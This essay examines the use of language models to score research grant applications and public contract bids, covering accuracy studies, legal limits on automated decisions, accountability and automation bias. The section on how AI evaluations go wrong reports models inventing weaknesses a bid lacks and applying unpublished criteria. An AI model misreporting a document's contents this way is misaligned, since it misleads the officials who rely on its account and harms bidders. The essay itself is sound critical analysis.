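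Comparing proposals in pairs has produced better agreement. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to requests for time on three instruments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read two proposals at a time, summarised and compared them, and named a winner or a tie. The researchers used the results to give each proposal a strength score. A proposal with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three out of four comparisons.

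Comparing every pair of N proposals takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. Thirty proposals need 435 comparisons, which cost about 2 dollars in total. The researchers estimate that a single human review of each proposal would cost about 1,650 dollars.

The rank correlation between the model's results and human scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across rounds of applications, and was typically about 0.6. These figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers broke ties in each ranking by using the other, which makes the two more alike. They report that the correlation rises to at least 0.5 if they leave out the 10% of proposals with the largest disagreements, but a city can't leave out the bids on which its board and its tool disagree.

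The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, uses AI to screen out grant applications. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation trained three language models on earlier applications and their scores. If all three models place an application in the bottom class, two human reviewers look at it. If either reviewer has a reasonable doubt, the application goes to full review.

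In 2022, the foundation tested the system alongside its usual process without acting on the results. All three models flagged 116 of 546 applications, and the reviewers decided that 30 of those should stay in. Of the other 86, one won funding through the usual process. At the programme's success rate of roughly 5%, 86 applications chosen at random would have included about four funded projects, so the screening did better than chance.

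The funded project that the system would have removed was very different from those that usually succeed, and both human reviewers had agreed to drop it. They had also agreed to drop another project that went on to win funding, which the models had not flagged. When the foundation used the system on live applications in 2023, it flagged 98 of 493, and reviewers returned 35 to the competition. Nobody can know how many of the other 63 would have won, because nobody reviewed them in full. In 2025, the system flagged 122 of 714 applications, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

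### Why agreement with reviewers is a weak standard

If reviewers rarely agree, a tool can agree with them as much as they agree with each other and still be a poor judge. Suppose each reviewer's mark is the application's true quality plus an independent error. If two reviewers' marks have a correlation of 0.24, as in the UK data, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only √0.24, or about 0.49, with each reviewer. Gemma's correlation of 0.19 with a reviewer would then imply a correlation of about 0.4 with true quality, compared with 0.49 for a reviewer.

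This calculation favors the model because it assumes that reviewers share no prejudices. If they all distrust unknown universities, the calculation treats that distrust as part of true quality, and a model scores higher for copying it.

Human marks can also be unreliable in other ways. In Croatia, the science foundation's appeals committee found that reviewers' average scores sometimes differed by six points or more even after the reviewers had tried to reconcile them, according to srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*. The committee also reasonably suspected that reviewers had used AI to write reviews. If so, testing a model against those reviews would partly measure its agreement with another model.

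How closely AI appears to agree with people also depends on the measure used. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compares AI and human scores for 504 papers submitted to an AI conference. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.88 against the average of a paper's human reviewers, while a human reviewer left out of that average scored 0.84. But a model that gave every paper a middling score would never be far wrong on this measure, and could beat a good reviewer who used the whole scale. In a harder test, Claude's scores put an accepted paper above a rejected one 71% of the time. The paper adds that agreement with people does not rule out a bias towards certain ways of writing.

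Results would be a better standard, but they are hard to measure. Ding and colleagues checked whether highly ranked proposals led to more publications, using a measure on which a random order would average about 0.5. For one instrument, the human ranking scored 0.47 and the model's 0.48; for another, they scored 0.51 and 0.54. The model was no worse than people at finding productive proposals, as the researchers conclude, but neither ranking was clearly better than chance. The test covered only accepted proposals, so it did not measure how well people or the model identified the worst ones.

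A city can avoid much of this problem by creating test cases with known answers. It could halve the training hours in one old bid, remove the insurance certificate from another and change only the company's name in a third. Only the first two changes should affect the evaluation. UKRI, the body that oversees the UK research councils, plans to compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. Adding test cases like these would make that trial much more informative.

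### What differs between grants and contracts

A research funder picks many winners from hundreds of applications, so it can benefit from a tool that is right slightly more often than chance. But a city usually picks one company from a few, and a tool that is right about 60% of the time doesn't help much with that choice. The city also can't reject the weakest bids unread if it has promised to score every eligible bid.

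Funders can often use a ranking alone, but a city that adds price points to quality points also needs the gaps between the quality marks to be accurate. In the study by Thelwall and colleagues, the models' marks were higher than the reviewers' and much closer together. The spread of Gemma's marks was about a third of the spread of the reviewers' marks.

Suppose the board gives X 70 for quality and Y 90, and Y wins overall by 87.3 to 82.0. A model ranks the bids in the same order as the board but puts them closer together, with 80 for X and 87 for Y, so X wins by 88.0 to 85.5. The model's narrower range has given price more influence than the city intended. A statistician could stretch the marks to match the human range, but would need many bids with human marks to do it well, and a typical competition has only a few. Paired comparisons have a similar problem because they show which bid is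 better but not by how many marks.

Contract decisions also require better reasons, because the body that hears a bid protest will look at how the evaluation board reached its conclusions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests about federal contracts, rejected one in November 2026 partly because it found the agency's evaluation "reasonable and consistent with the stated evaluation criteria" (*Senture, LLC*, 2026). A model could predict the board's marks perfectly and still fail that test if nobody could explain the marks using the published criteria.

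Bids are better suited to extraction and checking by AI than grant applications are, even if they are no easier to score. Much of a maintenance bid consists of facts and promises that the city can check, such as the number of electricians, while a research proposal asks experts to predict whether an idea will work.

### Tests on real bids

There is less direct evidence on bids. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tried a language model on 268 old applications from IT suppliers that wanted to join a government-wide purchasing panel, according to iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews*. The model reviewed each supplier's case study together with an assessment officer. The agency then planned a live pilot, also pairing AI with a person. This is close to evaluating bids, but joining a panel only allows a company to compete for later work.

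The US state of Georgia designed an experiment that covers more of the process, according to NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers. AI extracts and scores information from suppliers' documents, with a record of how it reached each result. Human evaluators then make the decision.

*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) compares real bids from four public procurements in Australia and New Zealand with versions an AI system wrote for the same forms. Language models judged whether each answer addressed the question or just restated it. The study is useful for understanding how AI writes bids, but it doesn't test whether a model would give the same marks as an evaluation board.

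Suppliers of evaluation tools publish more impressive figures. Valiance Solutions, an Indian company, advertises accuracy of over 98.7% for a tool that has processed more than 16,000 bids at a large state-owned oil company, according to The Tribune's *Valiance Solutions Launches Tender Intelligence, an Enterprise SaaS for Government Procurement*. If that figure is the share of whole bids evaluated correctly, the tool got about 200 of them wrong. If it is the share of individual checks, and each bid needs 80, the tool makes about one error per bid on average. A buyer would need to know which share it is and who decided the right answers.

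A city can get better evidence from its own archive by running a tool on 30 finished competitions and having a second board, which hasn't seen the original marks, score the same bids. It would then count how often the tool and the second board would each have changed the winner. Without the second board, the city could mistake ordinary human disagreement for errors by the tool.

### How AI evaluations go wrong

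A language model can report a weakness that a bid doesn't have, as TRAX International alleges happened with its Army bid. An official can quickly disprove a false statement about what a bid says by looking at the page. It is harder to disprove a false claim that something is missing, such as a plan for staff absences, because somebody has to search the whole bid, including the appendices and any tables the software may have failed to read. The board should do this search for every alleged omission that would lose a bidder marks.

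The model may also apply criteria that the city never published, which K&L Gates lists among the risks. For example, it might give Y credit for an international certificate that the request doesn't mention. If the certificate appears in the model's reasons, an official can delete it and correct the mark. But the certificate could also raise the mark without appearing in the reasons. To check for this, the city can remove the certificate from a copy of the bid, run the evaluation several times on each version, and compare the marks.

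Models trained on past decisions are especially prone to this because they may have no explicit criteria. The la Caixa models compare each application's text with that of earlier applications, so they can flag a good project just for being unusual. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues found no evidence that the foundation's earlier human scores contained systematic bias the models could copy.

The foundation retrains its models every year. As the system develops, the foundation expects to add the applications it has screened out to the training data as further examples of weak ones, although they never received a full review. As with the road-repair forecasts, a tool trained this way on bids could learn from its own past rejections to predict that new types of company will lose.

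A misunderstanding by the tool does harm when it affects some bids differently from others. Suppose the city asks for repairs within one working day, and the tool treats this as 24 hours. It then marks down every company that copied the city's wording and favours the one that happened to write "24 hours". An error that adds five marks to every bid does no harm, because the order stays the same.

People make such mistakes too, but several evaluators are less likely to all make the same one. In the contest between X and Y, averaging three evaluators' marks would cut the chance of the wrong result from about 40% to about 33% if their errors were independent. Running one model three times would help less, because each run may repeat the same misreading of the request.

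Companies will also adapt their bids to the tool. K&L Gates warns that they may present their finances or experience in a way that an AI tool will rate too highly. Estonia's research council plans to test AI evaluation, which has raised a similar concern. Mari Moora, a vice rector at the University of Tartu, warned that researchers may write for the algorithm instead of explaining their ideas as well as they can, according to ERR News' *Prorector*. The Portuguese model tended to agree with applicants' own labels, which suggests that a confident description could sway a tool even when the applicant doesn't intend to mislead.

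If many companies use AI to write their bids, the quality marks may also be closer together. Local Government Lawyer, a UK legal news site, notes that companies responding to the same request could submit very similar or identical answers, so buyers will need skilled evaluators and scoring methods that can pick up small differences. But small differences in wording are a poor guide to which company will repair the school's heating on time. The city would learn more by calling each company's previous customers and interviewing the proposed manager, as long as it states in the request that it will do this and how it will score the results. It should also write the promises that earned marks into the contract, with a penalty for breaking them, so that companies gain less from making promises only to win marks.

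## What the law reserves for a person, and who answers for the award

A US federal agency can have software analyse every bid, but in a major competition one official must still choose the winner. Italy lets contracting authorities automate contract decisions as long as a person can overrule the result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the best-known European law on automated decisions, protects people, not companies, so most bidders cannot use it. None of these laws fully settles who should take the blame when a person approves a tool's mistake.

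### What US agencies may not hand over

US agencies may not hire contractors for "inherently governmental" functions, meaning work so closely tied to the public interest that government staff must do it. The FAR Council lists these functions in its *FAR Overhaul* text on acquisition planning. They include awarding contracts, approving evaluation criteria, voting on a source selection board and deciding whether a contract's costs are reasonable. The list also includes determining budget policy and setting programme priorities for budget requests.

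A second list covers work that contractors may usually do, but that can become off limits depending on how they do it. Examples are modelling workloads for a budget and helping with the technical evaluation of bids. A contractor may vote on a source *evaluation* board, but not on a source *selection* board.

Neither list mentions AI. If an agency runs a tool on its own computers, no contractor is performing the function, so the ban does not literally apply. But it would be strange if a company's software could award a contract that the company's experts could not. The lists also contain exceptions that resemble automation. An agency may let a contractor buy supplies at prices within a set range, or examine routine invoices. The Defense Logistics Agency's automated orders work in much the same way, because officials set the conditions and the system buys within them.

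The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a rule proposed in June, deals with contractors who influence decisions without making them. Agencies would have to give special oversight to any service contract that produces recommendations or analyses for government decisions. They would need enough qualified staff to supervise the work, and contractors' documents would have to carry a label or disclosure. With few exceptions, a contractor hired for advice could analyse bids for a new contract only if the agency head found that no trained government staff were readily available.

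It is unclear whether paying for an AI tool counts as hiring someone to analyse bids. The proposed rule excludes routine information technology services, so an ordinary software licence probably falls outside it. But if the supplier's staff load the bids, adjust the instructions and send back a list of weaknesses, the arrangement looks much more like hiring people to analyse bids. An agency should settle this question before it gives the supplier access to any bid.

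Agencies must also confirm in writing that a service contract includes no reserved functions. The assessment should focus on how much the service would restrict officials' discretion, responsibility or accountability. This would be a good test for AI tools too. A tool that finds the page where each bidder describes its staff training leaves the board free to give any mark, but one that fills in the marks and requires a written reason for every change restricts the board considerably.

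### The deciding official's own judgement

For large negotiated contracts, the most important clause covers the final decision. CustomsMobile's *15.308 Source selection decision* reproduces the version in force in January 2026. The deciding official must compare the bids against all the published criteria. The official may use other people's reports and analyses, but the decision must represent the official's "independent judgment". The official must also record the reasons for the decision, including what the government gains by paying more for a better bid.

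Under *Subpart 15.3* of the same regulation, the contracting officer is the deciding official unless the agency head appoints someone else. The Department of Energy's *Source Selection Guide* (2025) adds a requirement for an "in-depth and independent review" of the evaluation board's work. The official may read the bids and draft reports and attend the bidders' presentations, but must attend all the presentations if they attend any.

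The deciding official has more freedom in US federal buying than in most European competitions. In the school maintenance example, X beat Y by 88.0 points to 87.3. A US official using a tradeoff process, which allows the government to pay more for a better bid, could still choose Y by explaining why its better plan was worth another 200,000 euros. A European city that has published its weights and formula must choose X unless it finds a mistake in the scoring. A tool that picks a winner therefore replaces more of the US official's job, because the European official's main task is to find errors.

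This clause covers negotiated competitions, not the simplified purchases that the Defense Logistics Agency automates. An agency can comply with the clause's wording and still let a tool do most of the evaluation. US Special Operations Command stated in a request for bids that AI might summarise bids, check them against the requirements and highlight strengths, weaknesses and risks. It also promised that appointed staff would make every final judgement. As Burr & Forman point out, strengths, weaknesses and risks are almost the whole basis for choosing a winner in a tradeoff competition. An official who signs the decision after adopting the tool's list unchanged has therefore exercised little independent judgement.

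### A rulebook with several versions

Anyone who looks up these clauses needs to know which version applies, because an April 2025 executive order started a rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The FAR Council first issued model text, which agencies adopted through temporary departures from the official rules. According to the questions and answers in *FAR Overhaul*, the model text does not apply to an agency until that agency formally adopts it.

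The General Services Administration adopted the new text on negotiated contracts from 3 November 2025. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, Koses (2025) told the agency's staff to follow that text instead of the official version. Koses told staff with questions to upload the new rules to GSAi, the agency's chatbot, and ask it first, then email the policy team if they still needed help. So AI already helps officials at this agency interpret the rules on who may decide.

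The FAR Council then began to make the changes permanent. The first proposed rules, in June 2026, covered 17 parts of the regulation, according to the White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026). These proposed rules move the list of reserved functions from the part on planning to the part on service contracts, and the FAR Council says its changes to that part are not substantive. The proposed rule on negotiated contracts followed on 18 September, with comments due by 19 October. By then, the council had begun eight of 12 planned rulemakings but had given no date for final rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

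*The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15*, by Edwards, includes a table showing that the clause on the final decision moves from section 15.308 to 15.205. The overhaul removes text that no statute or executive order requires, unless it is essential to sound procurement, so some of the clause's wording may not have survived. Burr & Forman still referred to independent judgement as a requirement in 2026. An official who plans to rely on an AI evaluation should read the wording that applies at their own agency.

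Edwards also criticises the rewrite for keeping the word "flaw" in its definition of a weakness, because nobody can tell what a flaw is in this context. Evaluators have always had to interpret the term. If an agency asks a language model to list each bid's weaknesses, the model interprets it instead, and its interpretation may change after an upgrade.

None of this amounts to the specific rule on AI in bid evaluation that contractors and lawyers were asking for in October 2026.

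### The "high-impact" category

The closest thing to a general US rule is a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights, safety or certain other interests, such as access to important government services. Agencies must test such a tool before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

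David Timm, a lawyer at Burr & Forman, complains that few civilian agencies report their bid-evaluation tools as high-impact, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*. He thinks the agencies have either not put the required safeguards in place or not disclosed them. The Defense Department, by contrast, has mentioned its use of AI in several recent requests for bids.

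A third possibility is that the agencies think the category does not apply. They could argue that a summary is not a principal basis for an award because the evaluators also read the bids, or that OMB was mainly concerned with people's rights and safety and not with lost contracts. The first argument fails if the evaluators work from the summary and rarely open the bids, because the summary is then a principal basis for the award.

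OMB could end the uncertainty by stating whether bid evaluation belongs in the category. An agency can now avoid the safeguards by describing its tool as an assistant.

### What European Union law covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, for example when a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. A self-employed electrician who bids as an individual and loses a contract can probably use this right, but a limited company cannot.

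The EU's Court of Justice widened the meaning of "decision" in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the lender could not explain the score.

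Suppose a city's tool gives the electrician's bid 52 marks out of 100 for quality, and the evaluation board almost always adopts the tool's marks. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, that mark could count as the decision even though an official signs the award. The city could not avoid Article 22 just by promising that a person has the final say.

The electrician could also ask how the tool arrived at the mark. In February 2025, the same court ruled that an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used their personal data. A complex formula was not enough. A company that came last in the same competition because of the tool would have neither right.

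Companies have other protection under procurement law, which requires equal treatment, published criteria and reasons for the decision, and lets bidders complain to a review body. But these protections don't specifically include a right to be told about automation or to have a person review an automated result.

The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, covers areas such as hiring, policing, access to public benefits and the credit scoring of individuals, but not the evaluation of companies' bids. The list does include tools for recruiting and selecting workers, but it would be a stretch to apply that to a tool that marks the CVs of a bidder's proposed staff, because the city is choosing a contractor, not hiring the contractor's employees. The Act's detailed duties on human oversight of high-risk systems therefore don't normally apply to a bid-scoring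 tool, although a city could write similar duties into its contract with the tool's supplier.

The current procurement directive requires something close to human judgement at two points. If a price looks suspiciously low, the contracting authority must ask the bidder to explain it before rejecting the bid. A company that faces exclusion for past misconduct can usually try to show that it has reformed, for example by paying compensation and changing its management. The authority must then consider the evidence and give reasons if it is not convinced. Software can handle the correspondence, but a person has to judge whether the company has reformed.

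This will matter more if the EU adopts the regulation the European Commission proposed in September 2026, which would widen automated checks of exclusion grounds. Automation would help most with the many companies that have a clean record. If a company has a conviction and a reform plan, a person needs to read the plan, so the system should send the case to an official instead of excluding the company automatically.

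### Italy's rule on automated contract procedures

Under Article 30 of Italy's 2023 public contracts code, contracting authorities are to automate their activities "where possible", including with AI, subject to conditions set out in the article.

When an authority buys or develops a tool, it must secure access to the source code, the documentation and anything else needed to understand how the tool works. It must also include terms on support and maintenance that provide for correcting errors and unwanted effects. The authority must reduce the risk of errors, correct the causes of inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. It must publish a list of its automated tools on its website.

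Three principles apply to the decisions themselves:

- Every company has the right to know that an automated process concerns it and to receive meaningful information about the logic.
- The process must include a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or rejecting the automated decision.
- The authority must take technical and organisational measures to prevent discrimination against companies.

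These principles come from court cases about teachers. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts, and some teachers were sent far from home and could not find out why. In two decisions in 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that public bodies could use algorithms, but required that the algorithms be understandable and that a judge be able to review them. The second decision set out the three principles, drawing partly on the GDPR. Article 30 extends them to companies, which the GDPR does not protect.

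Article 30's principle on human contribution could mean that a person must examine every decision, or only that a person must be able to step in. Even on the looser reading, the word "capable" implies that the person could reject a wrong mark, which requires access to the bids, some understanding of the tool and enough time. A signature from an official who receives only a ranking and a button should not satisfy the article.

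Another article of the code requires an expert board, with an odd number of members and no more than five, to evaluate the bids when quality counts towards the award. An Italian city could therefore automate buying from a catalogue by price much more easily than scoring a cleaning plan.

The source-code condition is hard to meet with a commercial language model. The leading companies don't disclose the inner workings of their best models, and even a complete copy of a model would not explain why one bid got four marks and another got three. An authority could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or limit the commercial model to finding passages that officials then check. Ordinary code for price formulas and eligibility rules meets the condition easily.

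The published list of tools may be the most useful part of Article 30 for other countries to copy. It costs little, and bidders can use it to work out what to ask about before they submit an offer. But Article 30 sets no penalty for an authority that ignores it, so enforcement depends on companies taking complaints to court.

### How Canada and the UK draw the line

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department answers a questionnaire about a planned system to get its impact level, from I to IV. The level reflects the likely effects on people's rights and health, the economic interests of people and organisations, and the environment, as well as how long those effects last and whether they can be reversed. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

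An order of soap would fit easily into level I, but the two-year cleaning contract is harder to place. Its effect on a losing company is moderate, which suggests level II, but also hard to reverse, which suggests level III. The level determines whether a person has to make the decision, and the department that wants to automate fills in the questionnaire.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a different test, under which a decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act allows most such decisions but gives the people affected a right to be told about the decision, comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Like the GDPR, it protects individuals, not companies.

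An official who approves a recommendation in one second would meet the wording of the Canadian requirement, because a person made the final decision, but would probably fail the British test. However, the British test applies equally to a contract for soap and a contract for a hospital, while the Canadian impact levels concentrate attention on the decisions that matter most. A city writing its own policy could combine the two, using impact levels to choose which decisions need a person and the British test to judge whether that person did anything.

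| Rule | Does it protect a company that bids? | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Acquisition Regulation | Yes, in negotiated competitions | Choose the winner using independent judgement |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, only individuals | Take a real part in significant decisions, with exceptions |
| UK data law | No, only individuals | Intervene on request if the decision was solely automated |
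| Italy, Article 30 | Yes | Be able to check, confirm or reject the result |
| Canada's directive | Probably, for federal decisions | Make the final decision at levels III and IV |

### Who answers when the award is wrong

Suppose an AI tool reports that bidder Y has no plan for staff absences, although the plan is on page 212 of its bid. The evaluation board copies the finding into its report, the deciding official signs, and Y loses the contract.

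Y's legal claim is against the city. A court or review body can usually cancel the award or order the city to evaluate the bids again, and Y can sometimes get compensation. It makes little difference to Y whether a person or a program made the mistake. The city then has to work out who was responsible.

The tool's supplier normally answers only to the city, under a contract that may limit what it has to pay. The EU's new product liability directive, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, but only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover the loss of a contract. A city that wants the supplier to bear some of the risk has to negotiate for it. For example, the contract could require the supplier to pay part of the cost of repeating a competition if the tool fails in a way the supplier promised it would not.

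The official who signed the award could be blamed for a mistake they may have had no practical way to find. If five companies submit 300 pages each, an official who has four hours and takes two minutes per page can read 120 of the 1,500 pages, or 8%. Unless something draws attention to the page with the mistake, the official will probably never see it.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The signatory likewise absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the supplier that built it and the managers who introduced it. On this view, a signature requirement can make things worse, because it lets everyone else claim that a human was in charge.

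Defenders of requiring a person's signature reply that accountability involves more than blame. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to others, who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Nobody can dismiss a computer program or question it under oath. If no named person is responsible, the software supplier can say it only gave advice, the board can say it used an approved tool, and the manager can say the board did the evaluation.

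Requiring a signature can also prevent mistakes. Officials who know they will have to defend an award have a reason to ask how the tool was tested, to insist on more time or to refuse to sign. This works only if they are free to refuse. If a manager treats every refusal as a delay, the official carries the risk and has no more control than before.

The two arguments are compatible if the duty to explain an award is separate from punishment for it. The signatory should always have to explain the award, but should be penalized only for failing to do something they could reasonably have done. Italy's contracts code comes close to this. Officials can be personally liable for losses caused by gross negligence, which the code defines partly as omitting checks that could be expected of that official in the particular case. But under a 2025 Italian law on AI, the person who makes an administrative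 decision remains solely responsible for it, even if AI was used. A court could read that as protecting citizens from officials who blame the computer, or as putting the entire burden on one official.

Having a person's name on a contract does not by itself ensure that the person can answer for the award. The US military's PACE system used contracting officers' signatures, and those officers could have explained its rules to an investigator, but not why it had chosen a particular supplier.

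It is fairer, and more useful, to start with whoever could most easily have prevented the error:

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it | What that person or body should explain |
|---|---|---|
| The tool invented a weakness in one bid | Evaluation board | Why nobody compared the finding with the bid |
| The tool cannot read tables in scanned documents | Supplier, and the staff who tested the tool | What they tested before the tool was used |
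| The request gave price too much weight | Officials who approved the request | Why they chose those weights |
| The deciding official ignored a warning in the file | Deciding official | Why the warning did not matter |
| Officials had four hours for 1,500 pages | Head of the public body | Why the timetable allowed no real check |

In the page 212 case, the board bears most of the responsibility. Its members had the bid and the tool's finding, and needed only to search for the word "absence". The deciding official should still have to explain why they trusted the board's report. If the board had also been short of time, the head of the public body should answer for the timetable.

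### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than any other country in announcing that an AI would decide public tenders. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama told a party congress that an AI system called Diella would become a minister. According to 444's *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált miniszter került az albán kormányba* (2025), he said that decisions on public tenders would move step by step from the ministries to Diella and that tenders would become 100% free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that Diella was to manage and award all public tenders. The government gave no details of how people would supervise Diella or what would stop someone from manipulating it.

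Rama later said the government was using Diella to process data and give quick answers, not delegating final decisions to it, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). In the terms used for the cleaning contract, the plan had gone from full automation to decision support or a recommendation.

There is no sign that Diella has awarded any contracts. Around the first anniversary of its appointment, the head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that staff had barely finished writing the technical specifications. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports the interview. A system at that stage could not have been running the country's tenders, so officials must still have been signing the awards.

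Diella's existing job is helping people use the government's online services. Its video message in November 2026 cited more than 3 million interactions and help with issuing more than 160,000 documents, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The message listed no tenders and presented procurement as a new task.

Opposition politicians asked almost immediately whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped with a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. A presidential decree had made Rama responsible for creating and running the AI minister, but the government never named a person who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions, as El País (Uruguay) reports. Diella also has no ministry, staff or budget of its own. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court to decide who must answer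 for Diella's decisions.

The court has no Diella award to examine, so it may have to answer in the abstract. The case is a good opportunity to settle the question before any company loses a contract. The simplest answer would be to require a named official in the contracting authority for each tender, whatever system prepares the decision, and to hold the head of the agency running Diella responsible for how it works.

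Prosecutors have been investigating that agency, the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), and allege that its managers rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The agency's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest, and the authorities have ordered more than 40 million euros in assets seized. 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that no court had yet convicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and there is no evidence that anyone used Diella to commit a crime.

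The case nevertheless shows that a fair scoring system could do little alone. The technology entrepreneur Gerond Meçe says that in August 2025 men seized him, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless his company withdrew its complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors suspect that the group behind the tender scheme organised the kidnapping. A program that scored those tenders perfectly could not have protected a bidder who complained, or stopped someone who controlled the agency from writing the requirements to suit a favoured company before the scoring began.

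The investigation also supports the argument for named officials, because prosecutors could bring charges against the particular people who ran the agency and its tenders. But naming an official does not guarantee that the official will be punished. Prosecutors also accused Albania's deputy prime minister of violating the equal treatment of bidders, and as of February 2026 Rama was refusing to let parliament lift the deputy's immunity, according to El País.

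In November 2026, Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing, in which AI will analyse risks and prepare documents. Companies will no longer have to collect paperwork for each bid, because Diella will manage a virtual file on each company, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for other parts of the process. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that, contrary to the original idea, people will be able to check the whole process by hand.

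Manual checking would be a big improvement on a minister nobody can question, but the company files could become a new weak point. If a file wrongly shows an unpaid tax bill, the company could lose every tender it enters, and an official who checks only the scoring would miss the error. Before any tender depends on these files, Albania should name an official who must correct such errors and explain how they happened.

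## Making the final approval a real check

An official who approves 120 awards in a six-hour day has three minutes for each, enough to read a page and a half at two minutes a page. Approving an award takes one click. If refusing one takes half an hour, because the official has to reopen the file and write to the evaluation board, it uses up the time for ten other awards. The official's manager will also probably ask about the refusal but not about the approvals.

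Some approval screens prevent a thorough check, however much time the official has. If the screen shows a ranking and a summary but not the bids, the official can notice that the marks don't add up but has no way to find bidder Y's plan for staff absences on page 212.

Time and access help only if the official uses them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, such as marking a bid down for a weakness it doesn't have. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the tool raised no alert, such as not questioning an expired insurance certificate that the tool didn't flag. Approvers will usually find omissions harder to catch, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

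*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are most likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about at once. The 2026 paper adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. Both risks apply to a busy official reading a well-written draft report.

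### What earlier research found

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands on how people use algorithmic advice. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. They did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

In the second experiment, however, people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, showed neither pattern. The researchers suggested that a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert. An evaluation board could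 be similarly selective if it accepted a low mark for an unknown company without checking it but checked a low mark for a supplier it liked.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people often can't do what the policies require. They miss the algorithm's errors, and some of their corrections make decisions worse. The policies can then create a false sense of security and shift blame to frontline staff.

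Green would instead put the burden on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead. Three years later, Green was still pointing out that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green*, a University of Michigan news item).

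### Experiments on people reviewing AI advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory AI. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They reported at a conference that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, regardless of which AI gave it.

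In this experiment, rejecting 45% of the tool's recommendations did not prevent discrimination, so a city could be wrong to take a similar rejection rate as a sign that its officials were checking carefully. Changing the tool helped a little. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) found that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock system for predicting crime. The officers followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. An official with good instincts could catch a faulty recommendation this way, but would miss one that reflected their own prejudice.

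The most detailed results on language models come from a trial about food benefits in Los Angeles. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits that help people apply for these benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance to control each chatbot's accuracy.

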